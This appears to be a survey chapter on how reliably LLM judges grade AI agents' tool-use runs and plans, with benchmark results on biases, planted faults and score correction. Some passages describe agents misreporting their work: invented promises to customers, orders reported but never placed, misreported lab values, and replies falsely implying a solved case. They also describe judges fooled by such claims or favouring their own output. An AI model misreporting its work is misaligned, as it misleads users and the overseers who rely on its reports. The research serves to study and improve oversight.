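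In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), five models planned series of tool calls and six models judged the plans, with GPT-5.4 in both groups. A program also scored the plans against a known correct series. GPT-5.4 showed no overall preference for its own plans. But on sequence accuracy, which measures whether the calls are in the right order on a scale from 0 to 1, it overrated its own plans by 0.172 and any other model's plans by at most 0.008.

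Verma and colleagues treat this as a weak signal. They found it by looking back through existing results and ran no experiment to isolate the cause. They also can't repeat the measurement, because they used a hosted GPT-5.4 with no fixed version number.

The program's scores can also be too harsh, because it compares the calls position by position and deducts points even when two independent calls are swapped. In one example from the paper, a Llama model's plan with such a swap gets 0.33 from the program and full marks from a judge. If GPT-5.4's plans often differ harmlessly from the reference order, a judge that grades them correctly could look too generous. The other judges' grades offer a partial check. On GPT-5.4's plans for the hardest requests, when the judges could not consult the correct series of calls, GPT-5.4's grades were 79.8% in line with the program's, and those of the other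 five judges ranged from 78.4% to 81.2%. GPT-5.4 therefore judged its own plans about as well as the others did, although these figures average over four qualities and could hide a bias in one of them.

### Style, length and order

Judges can also favour work for how it is presented, whoever did it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) measured this with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In one set, the two answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple format for headings, lists and bold text. In another set, one answer was almost three times as long as the other but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it prefers the other one. A judge with no preference scores 0, and a judge that always chooses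 the formatted or longer answer scores 1.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be justified. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o in 53%. Two people are too few to measure human preference precisely, but most of the judges chose markdown much more often than they did.

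Order had almost no effect in this study. With two identical answers, no judge's preference for either position exceeded 0.04. But this is an easy test, since a judge can recognise identical answers and call a tie. When the answers differ, order can still affect the verdict, even if the judge favours neither position overall. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a small trial of a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model showed only a slight average preference for either position, yet it gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also reports that sensitivity to order varies widely among judges that can read images, and that length affects them even more.

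All of these figures come from single answers, and much less is known about trajectories. None of the evidence on style covers them. For length, KC proposes padding a trajectory with redundant steps to see whether a judge prefers the longer version, but reports no results. The closest evidence comes from the complaint conversations, where Ng and colleagues found that doubling an agent's total word count went with a GPT-5 score about 0.2 points lower on the five-point scale, after adjusting for the agent and the complaint. This doesn't establish a bias against length, because a conversation that goes badly may also need more words.

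The evidence on order effects is more direct. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that some judges change their decision on whether to allow an agent's proposed action when the same evidence appears in a different order.

A flattering description can matter more than any of these. Malacaria and Zhang included a deliberately poor security plan, which scored 1.76 out of 6 without a label and 3.44 when labelled "optimal defender". The best plan still averaged 4.82 without a label, but the mislabelled plan beat it in 26% of comparisons. It won 71% in a version where the judges gave numerical scores and the instructions didn't mention reducing risk. These were plans, not records of completed work, but an agent's own account of its work can also sway a judge. Mohammadi notes that judges struggle to catch false claims that a task is complete.

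## What a judge can see, and which planted faults it finds

A judge that treats every author alike can still misgrade the work. To measure how often it does, researchers need runs in which they already know the right grade for each step. Human annotators can supply grades, but they make mistakes too, so an apparent error by the judge may be the annotator's. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves.

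### One edit to a correct run

Software engineers have long checked test suites by putting a small error into a working program and seeing whether any test fails. Researchers test judges the same way, by taking a run they know to be correct, changing one step, and asking the judge about both versions.

At Mohammadi's support desk, the correct runs come from a fixed script that follows the written procedure and escalates the case when the customer isn't eligible for a refund. An automatic test confirms that the script breaks no rule in any case. A program then edits the list of tool calls at one step, for example by deleting the eligibility check, and runs the edited list in a fresh copy of the shop. Replaying the calls keeps the record consistent with the edit. If the edited run requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist, the record contains the error the shop actually returned.

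This leaves nothing for an annotator to decide. Mohammadi knows each fault's type, the step where it occurs, whether it changed the end state or the reply, and which clean run it came from. The test set has 400 runs, of which 100 are clean and 300 are faulty, 50 with each of six faults. Of the faulty runs, 175 contain silent faults. The other 125 contain what Mohammadi calls loud faults, which lead to the wrong refund or leave the case unresolved. The reply isn't part of the end state, so a false promise to the customer is a silent fault.

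### Flags on faults the judge cannot see

Mohammadi used one model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, as two judges. The reply-only judge saw the customer's request and the final reply, and was told not to treat unseen steps as evidence of a failure. The step judge saw every thought, tool call and result, and had to check each step against the procedure.

Four of the six faults leave the reply exactly as it was in the clean run, so the reply-only judge received the same text for both runs and couldn't have detected these faults. Its recall, the share of faulty runs it flagged, was still between 34% and 76% depending on the type of fault, which could be mistaken for partial success.

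Paired discrimination corrects for this:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge that flags every faulty run and no originals scores 1. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall but scores 0, as does one that flags at random.

| Planted fault | End state | Reply | Reply-only judge: recall (Δ) | Step judge: recall (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Intact | Same | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
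| Requests the policy for an invented product | Intact | Same | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | Intact in half the runs | Same | 74% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | Wrong | Same | 76% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Wrong | Changed | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Intact | Changed | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

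The reply-only judge's recall varies between faults because it flags some kinds of case more often than others, even when the run is clean. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. The two faults with recall around 75% can occur only when a refund is due.

Recall is also misleading about which faults affect the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but the paired scores are only 0.39 and 0.05, and they come entirely from the two faults that change the reply. The high recall on loud faults therefore doesn't show that a judge of replies catches most of the harmful errors. When Mohammadi later ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, recall on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and their paired score was still zero.

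### What changes when the judge sees the steps

The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its actual false-fail rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Excluding runs that stopped early, where the fault is an action the agent never took, it named the right step for every fault it detected. However, it gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it detected.

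The two judges had different instructions as well as different evidence, so Mohammadi also tested the other two combinations. Telling the reply-only judge to check each step didn't help, since it had no steps to check. Showing the judge every step but asking only about the reply gave a paired score of 0.69 on the faults that left the reply unchanged. This judge still flagged every refund that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The judge had to see the steps to detect any of these faults, and its instructions affected how often it reported the less serious ones.

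### Missing evidence and poor judgement

The invented promises are a different kind of failure. In one run, the reply ends by telling the customer that the agent has also cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though no tool result mentions a subscription. The step judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

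The judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In 39 of those 41 cases its explanation discussed the reply, and in 11 it named the invented content and accepted it. Mohammadi used only four different promises. The judge caught the offer of a 10-euro voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs.

A judge can therefore miss a fault for two reasons. The fault may leave no trace in what the judge reads, in which case no model or prompt can help. Or the trace may be there, but the judge fails to notice it or doesn't treat it as a fault. The reply-only judge passed the cancelled subscription without being able to see whether one existed. The step judge also passed it, despite having the full record and the procedure, which allows the reply to assert only what the tool results support.

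Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the same step judge, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and for 32 of them, none of the three answers had flagged the run.

The small Llama model that flagged all 100 clean runs also had the full record. Its paired score was about zero, yet it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. It seems to have picked up some of the evidence without being able to tell when a run was acceptable. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, so a different one might have worked better.

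Only the zero for reply-only judges carries over to other judges, because it follows from the design and applies to any model that sees just the request and an unchanged reply. The other figures come from tests of two small models that run on a single workstation, using one simulated support desk and scripted runs of about six steps.

### The same test on medical records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the method to agents that use electronic health records to look up laboratory results and order drugs, tests and referrals. Of the 193 correct runs, 137 came from real agents and 56 from scripts. Ghafouri planted 416 faults of eight types, including the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory check and an order that the agent reported but never placed. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters served as judges.

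The table shows the average results when the judges had to examine each step. Each row adds one kind of evidence to the row above.

| What the judge reads | Δ when the fault leaves the answer unchanged | Δ when the fault changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| + tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| + responses from the record system | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
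| + the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first row reproduces the support desk result and also shows that a judge can have a fault in the text it reads and still be unable to detect it. To recognize a false potassium level in the answer, for example, the judge needs the laboratory result. Missing evidence also causes false fails. Judges flagged 39% of correct runs when they couldn't see the system's responses, and 7% when they could.

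Once the judges were given the whole run, they were good at spotting wrong patients, doses, units and codes, with paired scores from 0.83 to 0.93. They were worse at spotting missing steps and misused evidence, with scores from 0.45 to 0.74. They flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory check, but their paired score for this fault was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals.

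The judges scored lowest on misreported values, at 0.45, even though they had access to the true value. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which a judge had passed a faulty run as safe. In nine of them, the judge identified the contradiction between the reported value and the record but still passed the run. Hiding the agent's reasoning raised the score for this fault by 0.18. The faulty value often appears in that reasoning, so the judges may have given more weight to the agent's account than to the record.

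### Faults in research agents

Refund procedures and drug orders have clear rules. Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, have no single correct way to work. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, planted 472 faults in the runs and reports of such agents. The benchmark, REFLECT, has three groups:

- Reasoning (140 faults): the agent repeats a search it has already done, reflects without changing course, leaves out relevant evidence or makes evidence up.
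- Tool use (132 faults): it picks the wrong tool, drops a condition from the request, passes a wrong value, gets irrelevant results, cites the wrong source or states a fact that no source supports.
- Reports (200 faults): the text is incomplete, off topic, badly cited, short of evidence, false, badly written or incoherent.

In one example, an agent looking for dark matter results had finished with one experiment and was about to search for another. In the edited version, the agent searched for the first experiment again.

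Each judge scored the original and the faulty copy separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
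| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

These percentages can't be compared with recall or paired discrimination. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gave every run the same score would get 0%, while one that scored at random without ties would get about 50%. Qwen3-32B's 0% on reasoning is probably mostly ties, because a judge that guessed would sometimes favour the original.

A tie may also be reasonable, because the judges rated whole runs on a few scales from 1 to 5, and one repeated search in a long investigation might not deserve a lower mark. One of the report faults only changes "admits" to "admit". Another replaces "selenate" with "selenite" in a sentence about fertiliser. A judge that sees only the report can catch that change only if it already knows the chemistry. The low scores therefore reflect missing evidence and faults too small for the scale, as well as poor judgement.

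Scores rose when the judge graded one step at a time, with the earlier steps as context. On the reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 went from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. Part of the difficulty is therefore that a single fault hardly affects the grade of a long run. But nobody knows in advance which step is faulty, so the judge would have to grade every step. That costs more and gives the judge more chances to reject a correct step.

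REFLECT's labels are also less exact than those from the support desk. A language model wrote the edits without changing the surrounding steps or replaying the run. Two people then checked that each copy contained the intended fault and that the original did not. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.86, but the originals could still contain other faults. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a language model wrote the faulty examples, and a limit on output length silently cut off some of the texts. The usual summary statistics didn't reveal this, and someone noticed only by reading the texts. Mechanical edits can go wrong too, but a program can check them.

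BabelJudge, the toolkit by KC, uses mechanical edits. It defines nine for agents' runs:

- change the value of an argument
- remove a required argument
- add a meaningless argument
- swap one tool for another
- insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- delete an intermediate step
- alter a tool's result
- cut the run off halfway
- pad it with repeated steps

KC reports no detection rates for any of them. The small Qwen trial covered only written answers and used ten originals per language. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the original to a damaged copy 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili.

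### Whether stronger models do better

Larger models usually do better within a family. In the medical study, the paired score rose from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.81 for the 32-billion one, and from 0.69 to 0.77 between the two gpt-oss models. But the larger gpt-oss model also flagged 14% of correct runs, compared with 1% for the smaller one. Specialist training didn't help. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, scored 0.73, against 0.81 for the general model of the same size. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

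In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference between commercial models. They simulated 318 customer-service conversations in which the agent sometimes followed an altered version of the company's guidelines. Depending on the industry, GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the violating messages, GPT-4o 51% to 57%, and GPT-4o mini 15% to 27%. GPT-5 also did best on the compliant messages, naming the right guideline and giving the right verdict on about 92% of them, so it wasn't just flagging more of everything. Even so, it graded every message correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations.

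In REFLECT, the link between a model's strength and its skill as a judge is less clear. The smallest models did badly, but GPT-5 mini matched or beat the larger GPT-5.4 on reasoning and reports, and an open model was the best judge of reasoning. A stronger model reduces poor judgement on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't support choosing a judge by general ability alone. These studies predate the newest models, which may do better.

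### Planted faults and an agent's own

A planted fault usually breaks one rule at one step, whereas an agent's own mistakes can lead to others. The mix of faults also differs. Mohammadi planted six types of fault in equal numbers, then let the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 cases itself. The rules and the end-state check found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. These checks would have missed two of the six fault types, so there may have been more faulty runs.

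The step judge flagged only 6 of these 13 runs, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The planted ones end with "I am looking into this and will get back to you", an obvious sign of unfinished work. In the seven runs the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that reads as if the problem had been solved. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the checks, while the step judge flagged 4 of those 47. The sample is small, and the same model acted as agent and judge.

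Better evidence that real faults are harder to see than planted ones comes from computer hardware. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review code for 42 chip components, using both planted bugs and real ones that language models had made. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model wrote to look right, while a planted bug changes one visible symbol. The reviewers read finished code rather than the record of a run, so the gap may be larger or smaller when models grade agents' steps.

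Planted faults can also be harder to detect than real ones. Yang and colleagues kept an altered guideline for their conversations only if a judge model had missed the violation, so the detection rates they report probably understate how well judges detect ordinary violations.

Researchers can also plant the fault in the agent's instructions or tools and then run the agent. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compares this with editing finished records. On average, the judge found 74.3 of the 89 faults in edited records. With faulty tools, the agent often worked out the correct value from the context, which left no failure for the judge to find. These runs are closer to real use than edited records are, but someone has to check whether each one went wrong.

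## How accurate step grades are

Tests with planted faults show which errors a judge can find, but not how often it grades ordinary work correctly. To measure that, researchers collect runs or plans that agents produced unaided and compare the judge's grades with those from experts or a program.

### Whether a web agent succeeded

*AgentRewardBench* (2025), by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, is the usual starting point. Experts labelled 1,302 runs of web agents from five earlier benchmarks, recording whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it got stuck repeating itself. Because the labels cover whole runs, they can be used to test how well a judge assesses a run, but not how well it grades individual steps.

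The main measure is precision, the share of runs passed by the judge that had succeeded. The best judge reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. The researchers also report recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passes, which equals one minus its false fail rate.

Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so it isn't simply one minus the false pass rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs succeed, and a judge passes 250 of them along with 107 of the 700 failures. Its precision is 250 / 357, or 70%, and its false pass rate is 107 / 700, or 15%. If a weaker agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs and the judge errs at the same rates, its precision drops to about 38%. This may partly explain why one GPT-4o mini judge in *AgentRewardBench* had a precision of 84% on runs from one of the five sources and 49% on runs from another.

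The original judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports results for OpenAI's o4-mini using a judging procedure called WebJudge. On the runs from WebArena, one of the five sources, o4-mini had a precision of 81.2% but passed only 58.0% of the successful runs. WebJudge-7B, a small model trained for this task, had a slightly lower precision (77.5%) but passed more of the successful runs (72.3%).

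*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports the most recent results. It mainly studies fast models that return a probability instead of a written verdict, but includes Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison. On AgentRewardBench, these three had a precision of 77% to 89% and a recall of 35% to 65%.

The 70% limit on precision therefore no longer holds, but the newer judges reject between 35% and 65% of successful runs. A judge can raise its precision by passing only the clearest cases, so these figures don't show that newer judges are much better at telling success from failure. The newer judges are more useful to a developer who wants to be sure that passed runs are good than to one who wants to know how often an agent succeeds.

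### What an alignment score of 80% is worth

A single verdict on a whole run doesn't show the developer what went wrong. In AgentJudgeBench, Verma and colleagues had judges grade four aspects of an agent's work separately. In each of the 3,808 tasks, the agent gets a request and 8 to 19 tools, and must write the correct sequence of two to five tool calls. The agent never runs the calls, so the judge grades a plan rather than the record of a run. The researchers also instructed the judge to check argument names and ignore their values.

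Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard wording. The correct series of calls is the same for all three, but the harder wordings are vaguer about which tools and values the user needs.

In one hard task, a customer asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual, given how often and how much they normally spend. The correct series of calls checks the timing, checks the amount, and then combines the two results. Llama 3.3 70B planned the same three calls but swapped the first two, which don't depend on each other. Both a program and a judge model, QwQ-32B, scored the plan.

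| Measure | How the program calculates it | Program | Judge | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 − (missing tools + extra tools) / expected tools, with a minimum of 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter structure | Average over the calls: 1 if the argument names are as expected, 0.5 if there are extra ones, 0 if any are missing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence accuracy | Share of positions that hold the expected tool | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
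| Query coverage | Share of the expected tools that appear anywhere in the plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judge can give 0, 0.5 or 1 on each measure. The match is 1 − |program's score − judge's mark|, and the alignment score is the average of the four matches:

(1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1) / 4 = 83.3%

The judge loses points only because the program penalises the harmless swap.

Scores of about this size are typical of the hard wordings when the judge doesn't see the correct series. Verma and colleagues report that the judges' scores mostly converge on 77% to 82%. Scores for individual combinations of judge and agent range from 69.0% to 84.6%, and they depend much more on the agent than on the judge. Each of the six judges averages between 77.9% and 79.7% across the five agents.

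Verma and colleagues note that an independent judge would be expected to score 50%, which is true of a judge that flips a coin between 0 and 1. If the program's score is p, the two possible matches are p and 1 − p, which average 0.5. But a judge that gave full marks to everything would do much better. Its match on each measure would equal the program's score, so its alignment would equal the average score of the agent's plans. The researchers report those averages but don't compare the judges with them. The table makes that comparison for the hard wordings.

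| Agent | Full marks for everything | Six judges, default mark 1.0 | Six judges, default mark 0.5 | Six judges shown the correct series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 77.2% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

Under the standard instructions (the third column), the judges beat blanket approval by about 3 points on average, but they didn't beat it on Llama 3.3 70B's plans. The columns may weight the tasks slightly differently, so a gap of about a point means little.

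Blanket approval also explains much of the apparent effect of difficulty. On Llama 3.3 70B's plans, the judges' average alignment with the program's marks falls from about 95% with easy wordings to 84% with hard ones. A judge that gave everything full marks would drop from 96.1% to 84.5%, because the agent made more mistakes on the hard requests. The actual judges' marks were no closer to the program's than that.

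The judge's instructions encourage this kind of grading by requiring marks to default to 1.0 unless the plan has a clear structural fault. Verma and colleagues tested how much this matters by lowering the default to 0.5. Alignment rose by no more than a point for Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4, and they concluded that task difficulty is the main cause of the ceiling. For the two weakest agents, alignment rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points, about as much as when the judges were shown the correct series.

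The default mark therefore explains a good part of the ceiling for weak agents but little of it for strong ones. Task difficulty could explain the strong agents' ceiling, but so could their mostly correct plans, since a judge that approved everything in them would still score near 80%. GPT-5.4's plans are the exception among the strong agents, because the judges beat blanket approval on them by about 7 points with either default. The judges must therefore have detected some real differences in those plans.

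The default also makes the judges look more consistent than they are. Pairs of judges gave the same mark 92.6% of the time without the correct series and 79.1% of the time with it. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the prompt, which pushes every judge towards the same mark.

The program's scores are imperfect too. One person checked 480 of them on hard tasks and agreed with 92.7%. Agreement was only 82.5% for parameter structure, mostly because the program deducts points for extra arguments that the tool accepts. Verma and colleagues report that the judges' alignment falls by 2.8 to 10.2 points when this person's corrections replace the program's scores. But the person corrected only 35 of the 480 scores, which can move the average by at most 7.3 points, so the larger drops are inconsistent with the procedure they describe.

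### When the judge sees the correct answer

A reference helps some graders but not others. In the mathematics trials by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers once it had a reference solution. In AgentJudgeBench, providing the correct series of calls helped QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120B, but it lowered the average alignment of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. The loss was concentrated in grades for the order of the calls, where Gemini's agreement with the program fell from 80.4% to 64.2%.

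To find out why, Verma and colleagues gave two judges the correct series for a different task. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B's plans on hard requests:

| Judge | No reference | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Gemini lost the same amount whether the reference was right or wrong, so the reference's content can't have caused the loss. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference it receives, while QwQ-32B reasons independently when the reference makes no sense.

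Gemini seems to apply a different standard when a reference is present but make little use of the reference itself, so "anchoring" is a doubtful description. If it had compared each plan with the calls for an unrelated task, it would have found almost every tool wrong and its score would have fallen sharply. The prompts may also contribute, because they differ in more than the reference. Marks "must" default to 1.0 in the version without a reference but "should" in the other, and the two describe good ordering in different words.

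It is also unclear whether a reference makes Gemini too strict or too generous. The paper's main text attributes the loss to judges that mark down harmless changes of order. But the program marks down the same changes, so such a judge should agree with the program more. The published examples suggest that a reference makes Gemini too generous. One request, about cheese contaminated with bacteria, needed three different calls, and the agent left out the last. Gemini gave the sequence full marks when it could see the reference and half marks when it couldn't.

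The control didn't include GPT-5.4, so it doesn't settle the matter for that model. The size of Gemini's loss is also uncertain. Gemini scored 82.2% in the main results with the correct reference on these same plans, which would make the loss 2.4 points rather than 5.7.

Most other changes to the judges had little effect. Turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off never changed its alignment by more than 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made at most a 0.6-point difference for one judge and 0.25 for another. A jury that combined the marks of all six judges scored 79.5% on hard tasks without a reference, about the same as the best single judge, because the judges mostly gave the same marks.

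The prompt's format mattered more. When Qwen3-32B graded Llama 3.3 70B, written criteria for each measure raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form question. With a second pair of models, the criteria raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

### Facts in the record, and what was possible or useful

A judge has more to read in OSWorld-Pro, where desktop runs can last hundreds of steps, than in a plan of a few calls. Wang and colleagues asked the judge to label every step and collected 67,264 human labels for comparison. A second person also labelled the runs independently, which gives a human score for each question.

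The scores use F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" labels and the F1 for "no" labels, so both labels have equal weight even if one is rare. A judge's answer on feasibility counts only if the judge picked the right subgoal. Its answer on progress counts only if it was right about feasibility, and its answer on completion counts only if it was right about progress.

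| Grader | Which subgoal the step targets | Whether the subgoal is feasible | Whether the step makes progress | Whether it completes the subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, most reasoning | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, most reasoning | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 |

With the most reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to the second person at identifying which subgoal a step targets and whether the step completes it. By the end of a run, Sol correctly judges whether a subgoal is complete for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the person. It trails the person by about 30 points on feasibility and 19 on progress. Luna, a smaller model that cost about a sixteenth as much to run, does about as well as Sol on targets and completion but much worse on progress.

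Sol's errors on feasibility are mostly infeasible subgoals that it marked as feasible. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases and Sol in only 5.1%, so Sol can have found at most a third of the cases that people found. If these shares also hold for the cases on which Sol was scored, its macro-F1 of 61.9 implies that it found about a fifth. That score is higher than the 46 or so that a judge would get by calling every subgoal feasible, but far below human performance.

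More reasoning made Sol worse at judging feasibility. With no reasoning, it called 9.7% of cases infeasible, which is closer to the human figure, and scored 67.5. But reasoning raised its completion score from 67.8 to 94.3. This gain is much larger than any seen with QwQ-32B, perhaps because a long run has more evidence for the judge to find and connect.

The questions require different kinds of judgment. If the subgoal is to save a file, a later screenshot may show that the file exists. Whether a subgoal was feasible depends on what would have happened if the agent had tried something else. Wang and colleagues give the example of a menu option that seems to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. Progress can also be ambiguous, such as when an agent adds a function to a program and introduces a bug in the same step.

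This suggests that judges do well on facts visible in the record and worse on what was possible or useful at the time. OSWorld-Pro is the best evidence for this, because people answered the same questions about the same runs. People also agreed less often on feasibility and progress, but their scores dropped by only a few points, so ambiguity doesn't explain the whole gap. The main limitation is that all the judges belong to one model family, because models from other companies returned errors when they received hundreds of screenshots in one request.

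*AgentRewardBench* appears to show the same pattern. In Subramanian's test, the newer judges had an F1 of 84% to 90% for repetition, which is visible in the record, and 27% to 34% for side effects, which can be recognised only by judging what the task called for.

But only 19 runs in that test had side effects, and rarity alone can produce such a gap. A judge that flags 80% of the runs with a problem and 10% of the runs without it has an F1 of 84% if half of all runs have the problem, but 24% if only 2% do. Recall doesn't depend on rarity in this way. On runs from AssistantBench, another of the five sources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 94% of the repetitions but only a third of the side effects. With so few side effects, this is weak evidence of a real gap, and a GPT-4o judge found all of them in the same runs, though it also raised many false alarms.

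AgentJudgeBench can't show whether judges are better at reading facts than at judging what was useful, though its results seem to suggest they are. Without a reference, the judges' agreement with the program is about 90% on argument names, which they can look up in the tool descriptions, and about 80% on the order of calls, which requires knowing what depends on what. But the agents usually got the names right, so a judge that gave full marks for everything would have scored 90.5% on that measure. None of the six judges did better, with or without the reference. The lower figure for order also includes cases in which the program was too strict.

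The results on planted faults only partly fit this pattern. Ghafouri's medical judges did better on wrong patients and doses than on skipped steps, as expected, but they did worst on misreported values, even though they could have checked those against the record.

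## How a judge's errors change scores and training

Developers rarely act on a single verdict. They compare the share of runs that each agent passes, or they use the grades to train a model. The third premise of the argument for verifiable outcomes is that judges' errors distort both. But false passes raise an agent's pass rate while false fails lower it, so the size of the distortion depends on both error rates and on the agent.

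### From error rates to a pass rate

Let p be the share of an agent's runs that are right, a the judge's false-pass rate and b its false-fail rate. The judge passes a share 1 − b of the right runs and a share a of the wrong ones, so it reports a pass rate of

q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

The same formula applies when a program or a person does the grading. The table compares how a lenient judge and a strict judge grade the same 1,000 runs of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

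| | Lenient judge (a = 0.60, b = 0.12) | Strict judge (a = 0.08, b = 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| Right runs passed, out of 200 | 176 | 138 |
| Wrong runs passed, out of 800 | 480 | 64 |
| Reported pass rate | 66% | 20% |

The strict judge reports the correct success rate, but only because the 62 successful runs it rejects offset the 64 failed runs it accepts. Almost a third of the runs it accepts are failures, which would matter to anyone who used those runs as training examples.

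How closely a judge's reported success rate matches the true one also depends on the agent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates the success rate when the true rate p is below a / (a + b) and understates it when p is above. For the strict judge, this point happens to be 20.5%. If the agent improved until it succeeded half the time, the strict judge would report 38.5% and the lenient judge 74%. A real gain of 30 points would then appear as 18 points in the strict judge's scores and 8 in the lenient judge's, because a judge with fixed error rates multiplies every difference by 1 − a − b.

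Judges' false-pass rates differ widely in practice. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of at least 45% for one older judge and close to zero for the judge it introduces.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

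p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the lenient judge, this is (0.656 − 0.60) / 0.28 = 0.20, the true rate. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong work equally often and whose pass rate therefore contains no information about the agent.

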